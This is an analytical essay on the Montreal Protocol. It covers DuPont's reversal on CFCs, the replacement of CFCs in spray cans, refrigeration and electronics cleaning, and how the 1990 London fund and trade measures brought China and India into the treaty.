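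In another version of the profit argument, the money comes from CFCs themselves, because a limit on supply raises their price. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Smith found that DuPont did not raise its prices to exploit the shortage, because it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes. Congress later taxed part of the windfall.

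The threat of American regulation fits the timing of DuPont's actions much better. DuPont helped to found a lobby when the EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, and it let its research on substitutes lapse when the threat faded. The threat returned in the mid-1980s, partly because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to follow up its proposal. The settlement committed the agency to a decision by late 1987. In 1986 EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating. In its position statement, DuPont asked for an international protocol, with any further American rules to be consistent with it. A year later the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Maxwell and Briscoe add that it supported the treaty on the understanding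 that European competitors would gain no advantage from its terms. DuPont had good reason to worry about this, because it had already lost a market to a national ban.

But if DuPont had chiefly feared unilateral American rules, its executives would not have encouraged the EPA to speed up the American timetable in 1991. President George H. W. Bush then moved the national deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995, ahead of the treaty's schedule. By then DuPont had invested heavily in HCFCs and HFCs, and every year that CFCs stayed on sale delayed the return on that investment. The profit motive seems to have grown stronger after the treaty, as the investment grew. It is a weaker explanation of why DuPont wanted a treaty at all.

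Fear of lawsuits is the explanation with the least support, though it is a reasonable one. Asbestos claims had driven Johns-Manville, a building-materials company, into bankruptcy proceedings in 1982. DuPont had promised to stop selling CFCs if they proved harmful, and breaking that promise would have looked bad in court. But a patient with skin cancer could hardly have traced it to ozone loss, still less to one producer's CFCs. Neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Smith mentions such claims, and DuPont sold CFCs for years after accepting that they did harm. The lawsuit that mattered was the one against the EPA, which brought regulation closer.

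DuPont attributed its reversal to the science. Heckert said that once hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act", and another executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. The timing supports this explanation, because nothing else known to have changed between Heckert's letter of 4 March 1988 and the announcement on 24 March could account for so complete a reversal. The science also had some influence in 1986, when the internal review persuaded managers that growth could not continue safely.

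Still, the evidence did not force DuPont to phase out CFCs. Falkner points out that the company could have kept defending the treaty as a sensible precaution, as most industries that used CFCs did. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, so he presumably knew much of what it would conclude by the time Heckert wrote his letter, though he may not have been free to tell DuPont. Whatever DuPont already knew, the findings became public on 15 March. DuPont's managers expected them to bring earlier deadlines, Congress was already considering a law stricter than the treaty, and the company's vice-president for external affairs warned that rivals would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont did not. The new science probably determined when DuPont acted, but how far it went depended more on what it expected governments and competitors to do next.

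### The European producers

Comparing DuPont with other CFC producers is the obvious way to test these explanations. Britain's ICI and France's Atochem were also large chemical companies with the money and skill to develop substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe think they had the same long-run economic interests as DuPont. They also had access to the same international scientific assessment. If either the prospect of selling substitutes or the scientific evidence were enough to make a producer support controls, ICI and Atochem should have come to support them too.

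European producers resisted for at least another year. In January 1987, European industry said it could accept a worldwide limit on CFC production only if the limit allowed some further growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Benedick told the Senate that European industry's main aim was to protect its market dominance and put off the cost of switching for as long as possible. He was describing his opponents, but the positions on record are consistent with his account.

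Governments mostly adopted the positions of their own CFC producers. Benedick recalled that company executives often served on official European delegations, and that the Community based its position largely on data from ICI, Atochem and West Germany's Hoechst. Jehn, in a post on whether the treaty can be a model for climate policy, writes that Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union were among the opponents of regulation because they were major producers. Britain and France continued to slow European decisions after 1987, and the Community took over a year to turn the treaty into its own law.

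European companies had not lost their spray-can market to a national ban, and they faced no regulator comparable to the EPA. An international limit would have taken away business that their American rivals no longer had. This contrast is some of the best evidence for the regulatory explanation, since the companies were similar in most other ways. However, DuPont's larger size and earlier start on substitutes could also explain part of the difference.

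Hoechst faced comparable pressure in Europe. Greenpeace campaigned against it from late 1987, and German makers of spray cans gave up CFCs. In December 1988, when a parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut, the company announced its support for an eventual phase-out. The following April it set a target of 1995, and the German government was soon pressing the rest of the Community for the same date. Falkner doubts that the campaign alone explains the change, because CFCs brought in only about half a per cent of Hoechst's turnover and the company was already moving out of cheap bulk chemicals.

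Because there were few CFC producers, governments could count output more easily and companies could share the cost of safety tests. But in Britain or France, one or two firms could supply most of the government's information about CFCs, and they had a strong incentive to supply it selectively. The industry was about as concentrated in 1980, when the American proposal failed, as in 1988, so its concentration cannot explain why agreement came when it did. It probably does explain why governments could move so fast once a large producer had changed its position.

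### Regulatory pressure or a lucky start

Defenders of the treaty as a precedent answer critics by arguing that DuPont changed sides because governments pressured it. The company's history is the strongest support for this argument. In 1981 DuPont had the same thin margins on CFCs and the same candidate substitutes as in 1986, yet it was opposing controls and cutting back its research. The main differences in 1986 were renewed growth in CFC sales and the expectation that the United States would regulate. The growth gave DuPont a scientific reason to accept a limit, but judging by its past behavior, the company might have asked for more research instead.

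DuPont had identified candidate substitutes by 1980, but finding them did not change its position. In 1986 it still had years of testing and construction ahead before it could sell them in volume. This sequence is also a reason to correct a common version of the "easy case" argument, repeated by Jehn, in which the producers accepted regulation only after they had found substitutes.

The treaty also did not need the whole industry's support. Governments adopted it while Atochem was still opposed and American demands went well beyond anything DuPont had endorsed. DuPont's change of position weakened the resistance in Washington. It also put on record an estimate that substitutes would take five years, which the EPA and environmental groups could then use to argue for a faster schedule.

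The critics have a case that the pressure worked because DuPont could give up CFCs without endangering the company. CFCs made up 2% of its sales and earned little, and DuPont could expect to sell replacements to the same customers, using skills it already had. Regulators did not create these conditions, which held in 1974 as much as in 1986. Jehn contrasts the CFC makers, for whom CFCs were one product among many, with fossil-fuel companies, which would have little left without their main product. Such a company might well fight threatened regulation harder.

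## Replacing CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and electronics

The cost and availability of substitutes varied by use. By 1987 American companies had been selling spray cans without CFCs for about a decade. Refrigerator and car makers knew of a promising replacement, but no one yet produced it in quantity. Electronics companies cleaned nearly all their circuit boards with CFC-113, a solvent that American military rules required. American industry still cut its use of CFC-113 for cleaning by more than 90 percent in seven years, and some companies saved money. If ready substitutes explain the treaty's success, electronics should have been one of the slowest and most expensive uses to change.

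### Spray cans

Rowland recalled in MIT Technology Review that in the early 1970s about two-thirds of CFCs went into spray cans. They were simple to replace there, because hydrocarbons such as butane also work as propellants, and a pump, stick or roll-on needs no propellant. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost every American company had switched before the federal ban of 1978.

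Hydrocarbons are flammable, so factories in cold climates needed gas detectors and forced ventilation. Mexican manufacturers avoided that expense by filling cans in open-air buildings, where the wind carried leaks away. Hydrocarbons were so much cheaper than CFCs that the Mexican industry led the change, with government support. Because the new cans weighed less, customers suspected they had leaked, so the government ran advertisements explaining that the lighter cans held more of the product.

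European companies had access to the same cheap propellants but mostly kept using CFCs. They denied that alternatives were available while exporting CFC-free cans to the United States. CFC producers assured their customers that spray cans did not endanger the ozone layer. In 1987 cosmetic and household sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the harm each does to the ozone layer.

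The availability of CFC-free spray cans made the treaty easier to sign. European governments could achieve much of a 50 per cent cut by requiring the cans that their own companies already made for export. Critics who call the Protocol an easy case are right about spray cans.

### Refrigerators and car air conditioners

A refrigerant has to evaporate and condense at suitable temperatures inside a sealed machine for years without damaging the seals or the lubricating oil. DuPont's early candidate, HFC-134a, still needed toxicity tests, factories, and compatible compressors and lubricants. Chemical companies would not build factories without customers, and car makers could not redesign their air conditioners around a chemical they might not be able to buy.

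The car makers moved first, jointly announcing that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available, although regulators had not finished approving it and nobody was making it commercially. Andersen and colleagues credit this promise with giving the chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty required it. By its own account, DuPont spent $500 million on substitutes over the next few years, and producers were supplying them by the early 1990s.

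MIT Technology Review attributes the investment to the treaty's clear date for the end of CFC production. But governments did not agree on that date until 1990. Before then, companies were responding to a 50 per cent cut and the expectation of a stricter rule.

Recycling reduced demand for CFCs in the meantime. Mechanics had commonly let the gas escape when they repaired car air conditioners. In January 1988 the EPA, car makers, equipment suppliers, a testing laboratory and several environmental groups began work on machines to capture and clean the gas. Car makers agreed to accept the recycled gas under their warranties and made their dealers buy the machines. Andersen and colleagues put sales of the machines at more than $2 billion within a year, a cost that descriptions of the substitutes as cheap usually leave out.

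### How CFC-113 became the required solvent

Solder sticks only to clean metal, so before soldering components to a circuit board, manufacturers coat it with flux, traditionally made from pine rosin, to remove the oxide. Flux residue can corrode the metal or let current leak between connections. CFC-113 dissolved the residue without damaging most plastics, and it was nonflammable and much safer for workers than older solvents.

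CFC-113 had itself been introduced as a safer substitute. In I-Connect007's *Learning with Leo*, Leo Lambert, a former engineer at the computer maker Digital Equipment, recalls that suppliers in the 1980s advertised fluorinated solvents as better for workers and the environment than the chlorinated ones they replaced. By the time Lea published *Restrictions on the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons for Cleaning Soldered PCBs* in 1988, manufacturers were cleaning almost all soldered boards with CFC-113. Lea called the coming limits a major issue that the industry worldwide needed to address urgently.

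The users were mostly large, well-known companies, including AT&T, IBM, Boeing, Motorola, Hitachi and Toshiba. EPA's *The U.S. Solvent Cleaning Industry and the Transition to Non-Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2004) attributes about 70 per cent of the CFC-113 used for cleaning in the United States to electronics. The armed forces and their suppliers were also important users. CPEO, an American environmental group, has published an estimate, based on 1989 figures, that the armed forces and weapons plants caused about 37 per cent of the country's reported CFC-113 emissions.

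Military specifications required contractors to use particular materials instead of setting a standard for how clean a finished circuit board had to be. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA Seeks Changes in Military's Rules for CFCs* (1989), the American forces required CFC-113 before anyone knew that it harmed ozone, and NATO forces then adopted it too.

In *Managing the Transition on a Global Scale*, William Kenyon, a DuPont researcher, explains that the requirement also extended to materials and tests around the cleaning step. The specification for flux was based on rosin, which suited solvent cleaning. Laboratories used CFC-113 and methyl chloroform, another ozone-depleting solvent, to test whether inks, adhesives and wire insulation would survive cleaning. Even the cleanliness tests were designed on the assumption that a solvent had removed rosin. Many military documents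 also banned ultrasonic cleaning, after some evidence that it had damaged components designed in the 1960s.

Military specifications could therefore rule out a better process. In the mid-1980s Westinghouse soldered very fine military circuits with a synthetic flux and, according to Kenyon, produced the most reliable joints in the programme. The military did not adopt the process because the flux did not meet the specification. Kenyon had pioneered that kind of flux, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, supports his view of the rules. It counted more than 9,600 military specifications and standards that required contractors to use ozone-depleting chemicals.

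Military rules do not fully explain the industry's dependence on CFC-113. CPEO found that the civilian plants of the 100 largest military contractors, which did not have to follow those rules, released 7.24 million pounds of it, almost as much as their military plants did. CFC-113 was a good solvent, and companies had little reason to look for another.

### Testing the alternatives

In 1988 Kenyon told a Navy electronics seminar about a blend that contained less CFC-113 and would work in existing cleaning machines. EPA officials in the audience were surprised to learn that military specifications did not allow it. The next morning Kenyon, Stephen Andersen of the EPA and several others from government and industry met to plan a way round the problem.

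The group measured how clean CFC-113 left a board, to use the result as a benchmark. It designed a standard test board and ran duplicate tests at two Navy sites, finishing in 14 months. The electronics trade body IPC published the results in October 1989 as *Cleaning and Cleanliness Test Program Phase 1 Test Results*. Suppliers could then submit other cleaning agents for the same tests, and a monitoring team would judge whether each was better than, equivalent to or worse than CFC-113. A later phase allowed companies to change the flux as well as the cleaning agent, or to skip cleaning.

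The military rewrote its rules much more slowly than the engineers finished their tests. In February 1989 Andersen told The Christian Science Monitor that a performance-based specification should be in place within a couple of months, and that about ten products were waiting for tests. According to GAO, the Defense Department had revised only one standard to allow alternatives by September 1991. The delay mattered less to companies with mainly civilian customers.

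### Water, and no cleaning at all

AT&T announced in January 1988, four months after governments adopted the treaty, that it had developed a water-based process that cleaned circuit boards as well as CFC-113. Water alone does not dissolve rosin flux, so Digital Equipment added a strong alkali that turned the rosin into soap. This left less ionic residue on its boards than solvent had. But water hardness and mineral content varied among its plants around the world, so the company had to standardise on deionised water. It also had to neutralise used cleaning liquid, in batches of about 100 gallons, before disposal. Other manufacturers washed boards in a hydrocarbon and rinsed them with water, which let them keep their existing flux.

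The more radical change was to stop cleaning. Fluxes that left very little residue had appeared in the mid-1980s. They contain only 2 to 4 per cent solids, mostly organic acids that soldering almost entirely consumes. AT&T engineers then built an ultrasonic sprayer that applied the flux in exact amounts. Kenyon writes that many companies considered for the first time whether their products needed cleaning, and found that with better process control they could skip it at little risk.

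Soldering without cleaning required close control of the flux. Before the sprayer was available, some factories making complex boards tested the flux's acidity every 15 minutes. Kenyon, writing during the change, expected most users to keep cleaning as a precaution. The EPA's 2004 review concluded that soldering without cleaning had become the most successful replacement in electronics. The two accounts probably differ because of timing, since companies became more confident with experience.

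Competing companies shared their methods for replacing CFCs through the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection, which the EPA set up with AT&T and Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment. Members discovered that multinational companies, including some in the cooperative, accounted for 80 or 90 per cent of the ozone-depleting solvents used in Thailand, in factories producing for export. The multinationals promised to stop using these solvents there within a year of stopping in their home countries.

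The EPA review gives these estimates for cleaning of all kinds in the United States:

| Year | CFC-113 used (million pounds) |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 134 |
| 1988 | 119 |
| 1990 | 94 |
| 1991 | 84 |
| 1992 | 47 |
| 1993 | 9 |
| 1995 | 3 |

Most of the fall came between 1991 and 1993, several years after the first companies showed they could manage without the solvent. Northern Telecom pledged in 1988 to give up CFC-113 and, according to *Industry News* (1993) in *Circuit World*, removed it from all 42 of its plants nine years before the treaty's deadline.

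The figures make the change look slightly more complete than it was. Some users moved to HCFC-141b, which also destroys ozone, though less of it. American use of HCFC-141b for cleaning reached 33 million pounds in 1995. Users had also stockpiled 53 million pounds of CFC-113 by the start of 1996, about 16 years' supply at the 1995 rate, evidently because some were not yet sure they could do without it.

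### What people expected it to cost

Some forecasts made before the phase-out were fairly optimistic. In 1987 an expert team that the EPA recruited from five countries estimated that new fluorocarbons would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. CFCs then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so the extra cost would have been $2.60 to $7 a kilogram. A car's air conditioner held roughly one kilogram. The team also expected capturing and reusing refrigerants and solvents to be cheaper and quicker to introduce than the new chemicals.

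DuPont's forecast was higher, at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, but it was for a selling price, which includes profit, whereas the EPA team was estimating production costs. Both parties had an interest in the outcome. DuPont hoped to sell the substitutes, and Andersen, who organised the EPA team, writes that the agency had hired him to make the case that replacement was feasible.

Other experts doubted that industry could replace CFCs in every use. In the interview *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), the American legal scholar Charles Sabel says that experts at the time expected working substitutes for only about half of the products that used CFCs. Governments in Montreal also agreed to cut CFCs by about half, as one would expect if they had asked for roughly what they thought industry could deliver.

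The forecasts for new fluorocarbons mattered less than expected because most users did not end up buying the chemicals. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of former CFC uses had moved to HFCs. The rest had adopted other technologies, stopped leaks or given up the product. This is a rough count by people who had promoted the change, and it describes the end of a process in which many users relied on HCFCs for years. Still, it may help explain why forecasts were too high for some uses. In 1987 forecasters could price a substitute chemical, but it was hard to put a price on a factory's discovery that it did not need to clean its circuit boards.

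The best-known cost figure for electronics comes from Northern Telecom, later renamed Nortel. In EHS Today's *Tapping Into EHS Value*, Nortel executive Margaret Kerr says the company spent $1 million on research and saved about $4 million in three years. The savings came from buying less solvent, no longer running and maintaining cleaning machines, and disposing of less waste. The EPA likewise claims in *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* that users often reduced their costs without losing quality.

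Nortel's result may not be typical, because companies that lost money on the change had less reason to talk about it publicly. Foxboro, a manufacturer of industrial instruments, spent about $500,000 on the conversion, according to *Toxics Use Reduction Case Study No. 29*. It stopped cleaning wherever it could, but some customers' requirements still made cleaning necessary, so it had to buy new equipment. The Defense Department expected in 1991 to spend far more, about $260 million, on testing and approving new materials for its most critical uses of all ozone-depleting chemicals. Unlike a telephone company, which could decide for itself whether a board was clean enough, an air force had to prove it for thousands of different parts.

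### Which came first, rules or substitutes

Pielke argues that technology made political action on CFCs possible, because the politics become much easier once a technical fix exists. In the 1970s Congress began with "nonessential" uses of CFCs and left the harder ones for later. The nonessential uses had ready substitutes, so banning them cost businesses and consumers little or nothing. Pielke accepts that politics also influenced technology, since the threat of regulation encouraged companies to look for substitutes. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the problem to the chicken and the egg.

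Sabel and the political scientist David Victor put much more weight on rules and institutions. Their 2022 book, *Fixing the Climate*, presents the treaty as a success of "experimentalist" governance, in which participants agree on a broad goal without knowing how to reach it. In a summary for PlenaMata, Salo Coslovsky explains that company engineers tried solutions and reported the results to committees of their peers, one for each kind of use, such as solvents or refrigeration. A central panel reviewed the findings and adjusted the goals. On this view, the problem looks easy now only because thousands of engineers solved it.

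Companies needed a reason to take part. Sabel calls this reason a "penalty default", a threatened outcome that is worse for everyone than what they could work out together. He compares it to a judge telling a divorcing couple that unless they share information and settle, the court will divide their property in a way that suits neither. A company that knows how to replace a chemical would normally keep quiet to avoid inviting stricter rules. If it expects a rule anyway, it has reason to speak before its competitors do, to try to shape it.

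In the electronics industry, the threat that prompted change came from American law. The Clean Air Act required labels on products made with ozone-depleting substances, but electronics companies could not trace thousands of small components back to their makers. Andersen and colleagues report that the EPA quietly agreed not to apply the rule to electronics. In exchange, the companies told their suppliers that they would buy only parts certified as free of these substances, and offered to pay more if necessary. The arrangement worked, but only because the EPA was willing to leave a legal requirement unenforced.

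In his history of the treaty, Parson also gives much of the credit to the assessment panels, which the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. The technology panel's first assessment excluded experts from the producers, and many of the panel's members came from companies and armed forces that were trying to stop using the chemicals. The members therefore knew which alternatives worked in practice, and many could act on what they learned.

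The two leaders of the committee on halons had unusual influence. Thomas Morehouse was responsible for ending the US Air Force's use of halons, and Gary Taylor chaired the committee that set American fire-protection standards for halons. Most halon emissions came from tests and training, which did not need halon. Electronics experts from the solvents committee also showed that ordinary water sprinklers could protect most computer rooms. Based on such findings, members agreed that richer countries would stop producing halons in 1994, two years before CFCs.

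But the panels cannot have started the change in electronics. AT&T announced its water-based process and Northern Telecom made its pledge before the technology panel had produced its first assessment. An American group did the benchmark tests, although Andersen and Kenyon also served on the panel. The panels contributed more by spreading what the first companies had learned and by giving governments reliable evidence for earlier deadlines.

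Andersen co-chaired the technology panel, so he is praising his own work, but he and his co-authors also list its failures. They say the foam committee promoted fluorocarbons too strongly and the refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons. Some members stayed on after their expertise was out of date.

The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni objects to Sabel and Victor's emphasis on institutions. In *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, she calls it "the real story" that the newer chemicals were more profitable for the big CFC producers. Higher profits help to explain the change in refrigeration, where those producers sold the replacements, but not in electronics, where the most successful replacement left solvent makers with nothing to sell. The savings went to the companies that had been buying CFC-113.

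Pielke's account fits spray cans in the United States best, since companies there had alternatives before the government ban, but it does not explain why Europe waited. Refrigeration fits his two-way version, because DuPont had a candidate early but nobody built the factories until controls were likely. Electronics best supports Sabel and Victor. Some of the technology, including low-residue flux, existed before the treaty, but hardly anyone used it until the prospect of losing CFC-113 made companies test it and question the old specifications. Critics can fairly reply that AT&T had a working process within four months of the treaty's adoption, so a substitute cannot have been far off. In 1987, though, nobody could be sure which uses would have a substitute that close.

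In 2004 the American space programme still had an exemption to use methyl chloroform in making the Space Shuttle's solid rocket motors, and some users were still cleaning oxygen systems with ozone-depleting solvents because replacements needed such extensive testing. Airlines had so much surplus halon that they saw little reason to change. The quantities of solvent were small, and the treaty could accommodate them because it limited production and trade but not the use of existing stocks.

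## London 1990: why China and India joined

Cheap substitutes lowered the cost of giving up CFCs, but governments still needed a reason to pay it. The ozone layer protects every country, including those that cut nothing, so each had some incentive to leave the cuts to others. Economists who call the case easy usually mean that this incentive was weak from the start because the key countries gained so much from their own cuts. The alternative explanation is that the treaty's rules overcame the incentive. The clearest contrast is between the United States, which needed little persuading, and China and India, which needed a lot.

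### The American estimates

In the late 1980s the EPA estimated the treaty's benefits and costs to the United States. Sunstein took the estimates from Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* and made them central to his argument in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | All members carry out the treaty | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
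| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country had acted. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by not cooperating even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. He adds that the President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, and that its study helped settle a dispute between the Reagan administration's EPA and its sceptical budget office.

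The EPA projected that without controls ozone would fall by 15.7 per cent by 2050 and by half by 2100. Through 2165, it expected more than five million skin cancer deaths and 25 million cases of cataract. Halving CFCs would cut those totals to 200,000 and two million. The agency put a money value on the harm and discounted future benefits at a low rate. The rate matters a great deal over such a long period. A benefit a century away keeps about 14 per cent of its value when discounted at 2 per cent a year, and less than 1 per cent when discounted at 5 per cent.

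Cuts by the United States alone would have delayed ozone loss but not prevented it. The EPA expected that with only American cuts, ozone would fall by 10.4 per cent by 2050 and by 49 per cent by 2100, because other countries' emissions would grow. The loss by 2100 would be almost as large as with no controls. With the treaty, the expected loss by 2100 was 1.2 per cent.

A 1997 Canadian study, which Sunstein also cites through Barrett, estimated that the treaty would prevent 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060, far fewer than the EPA had estimated. Much of the gap is presumably because the EPA's estimate covers another century. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a shorter version of Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), doubted that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method here at all. He may be right about the precise totals, but the conclusion that the United States gained by acting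 alone is hard to overturn, because the benefits would still have exceeded the costs even if the EPA had overstated those benefits fiftyfold.

The difference between the two columns is the extra $2.2 trillion that the United States gained from other countries' participation, at no extra cost to American factories. The United States could therefore afford to pay other countries to join.

### What China and India could have produced

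In 1986 the United States used about 364,000 tons of CFCs and halons, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). China used 46,600 tons and India 2,390. Per person, that was roughly 1.5 kilograms in the United States, a little over 40 grams in China and 3 grams in India. Both governments pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs.

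China and India's use of CFCs was about to grow, because economic growth was making refrigerators and air conditioners affordable for many more households. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India was planning to expand both its production and its use of CFCs. The patents had expired decades earlier, so they did not stop new producers. If both countries had reached 0.3 kilograms a person, the level below which the treaty let developing countries delay their limits, their 1990 populations would have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world production in 1985. Outside the treaty, they could have used even more.

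China and India had less to gain from cuts than the United States did. Sunstein notes that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, and skin cancer deaths were prominent in the American estimates of the benefits. Cataracts and crop damage also threatened India, but a government with many poor citizens could reasonably put refrigeration first.

The 1987 treaty offered developing countries a ten-year delay in complying and rather vague promises of help. It also already contained the trade measures. According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting. The delay and the trade measures had therefore not been enough to persuade most of them to join.

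### What members agreed in London

Representatives of sixty countries attended the June 1990 meeting, according to a law-review study by Gallagher. They had to persuade developing countries to accept a stricter treaty than the one most had declined to join. Rich members would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and the ten-year delay for developing countries would end in a complete phase-out instead of a 50 per cent cut.

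The main new incentive to join was the Multilateral Fund, which paid for such things as converting factories. Members set its first budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million, a third of the possible total, if China and India joined. Rich members contributed according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget.

China and India had made clear that they would not join without adequate finance. The London text gave developing countries some assurance that the money would arrive by stating that their ability to meet their obligations would depend on the financial help and technology they received. Developing countries also got half of the 14 seats on the Fund's executive committee, where a vote needs a two-thirds majority among both developing and developed countries. They had asked for technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms" but were promised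 only "fair and most favourable conditions".

The trade measures mostly dated from 1987, but they took effect in stages during the years when China and India were deciding:

- From January 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons from countries outside the treaty.
- From January 1993, they could not export them to those countries either. The 1987 text had banned such exports only by developing members, and the London meeting extended the ban to everyone.
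- In 1993, members were also due to stop importing a list of products containing the chemicals, among them refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and fire extinguishers.

The drafters had planned to consider also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered most electronics. Members dropped the idea in 1993, after the technology panel advised that detecting the tiny traces of CFCs in such goods would cost far more than it was worth. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

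From 1993 a member could also no longer subtract its sales to non-members when calculating its own consumption, so exporters had good reason to get their customers outside the treaty to join. To discourage new factories in developing countries, the treaty let rich members produce up to 15 per cent above their limits to supply those countries.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the payments and the trade measures work together. Suppose that cutting its use of a gas costs a country 6 and brings it a benefit of 1. The country also gains 1 from every other country's cut whether or not it joins, so those gains do not affect its decision. Joining leaves it 5 worse off however many others join, so it stays out. If ten countries are in this position, all ten stay out, although each would gain 10 at a cost of 6 if they all made the cut.

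Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, so that the country loses 1 for each member if it stays out. The table shows the country's payoffs from joining and from staying out, excluding its gains from other countries' cuts.

| Other members | Stay out | Join | Join and receive a payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| 4 | −4 | −5 | −3 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −3 |
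| 6 | −6 | −5 | −3 |

A country gains by joining once six others are members. A payment of 2 lowers that number to four. In general, a country gains by joining when the number of other members is greater than (c − b − p)/t, where c is its cost of cutting, b is its own benefit from cutting, p is the payment it receives, and t is the trade it loses per member by staying out.

The trade measures are useless below that number, because a country has little to fear from a boycott by two or three others. Some countries therefore have to join without being pushed. A country that gets a benefit of 8 from its own cut, at a cost of 6, will join without a threat or a payment because it gains 2 even if it acts alone.

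Suppose four countries of this kind have joined, and they offer to pay 2 to each of two reluctant countries, which makes joining worthwhile for those two. Each of the four pays half a unit per newcomer and gains 1 from that newcomer's cut. Once there are six members, every remaining country will join without being paid. Without the payments, membership would have stopped at four.

The OECD explains the real treaty in much the same way. It argues that the Fund brought in China and India, creating a critical mass, and that the trade measures then made joining worthwhile for practically everyone else. It calls this an "accelerator factor" because each new member shrinks the market left to outsiders. In the example, every outsider loses equally from the trade restrictions, which is too simple. A country with a large home market and few exports loses less, which helps explain why China and India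 needed payments when others did not.

### Barrett's case for the rules

Barrett gives the trade measures a larger role than Sunstein does. Inside Climate News, in an article that quotes him, calls the result a "self-enforcing" treaty, which governments have reason to join and obey although no court can compel them. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett's pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that payments ensured a developing country was no worse off inside the treaty than if there had been no treaty, while the threat to its trade ensured that it was worse off outside. In his view, the payments also made the threat more legitimate, because members were not punishing a poor country for refusing a bad deal.

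A threat of this kind works only if outsiders believe it, and restricting trade also hurts the countries that do it. Barrett thinks the ozone threat was credible because members were worried that production would move to countries without controls, which he calls leakage. They would have wanted to keep out a non-member's CFC refrigerators anyway, to protect their own manufacturers. But in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack both credibility and legitimacy. Trade measures for AI would also need to be credible and legitimate.

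He also writes that members never needed to impose the trade restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's list, which dates the ban on importing the chemicals from non-members to January 1990, when most developing countries had not yet joined. His claim is more accurate for the ban on products, because the main producers had joined by the time it was due to apply and there was little trade left to stop.

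Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable", but he thinks success was not inevitable and that the treaty's design mattered a great deal.

### Did countries cut only what suited them?

The strongest statistical support for the role of national interests comes from Murdoch and Sandler (1997). In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, they found that countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. Their related working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reported that national income and two measures of countries' tastes explained most of the variation in the cuts. If these findings are right, the treaty's early targets may have required only what rich countries were willing to do anyway.

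Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, re-examined the emissions data. He found that the compilers had estimated many of the figures to fill gaps, and that these estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme. He also argued that the method of estimation helped to produce the link with income. If a compiler estimates a country's emissions from the size of its economy, the estimated cuts will tend to follow the size of the economy, whatever the country really did.

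Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that these were the figures available at the time, so they were the right ones for modelling how policymakers responded. That is a fair defence for beliefs about other countries. But a country's own cut happened in its factories, so the most accurate number is the right one to use for it. Wagner's objection makes the finding much weaker, though it does not show that rich countries were acting against their interests.

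Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, used a different method from Murdoch and Sandler and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the emissions expected if countries managed CFCs together with those expected if each country managed them alone, and rejected the view that the treaty had no real effect.

Even if Murdoch and Sandler's original result is right, it covers only the years before most of the treaty's limits applied. Governments and companies may also have made some of those early cuts because they expected the limits, as Sunstein acknowledges. And the result has little bearing on China and India, whose use of CFCs was rising. National interest explains well why the United States and some other rich countries were prepared to start, but not how the treaty came to include countries whose interests weighed against joining.

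### Evidence from the countries that joined late

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the 1990 London meeting had agreed to provide the money both had asked for. The timing is better evidence that the money persuaded them than the requests are, because a government that planned to join anyway would also have had good reason to ask. Neither country had joined when the treaty offered only extra time to comply and the prospect of trade bans on non-members.

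But other things also changed between 1987 and 1992. The import ban took effect and the export ban was approaching. Large producers had announced that they would stop making CFCs, so a country that stayed out was committing itself to an outdated technology. Inside Climate News attributes India's decision to the shrinking market for its CFCs and the promise of payments. Nobody can tell from the dates alone how much each one mattered. The Fund was probably necessary to bring in China and India, but it may not have been sufficient.

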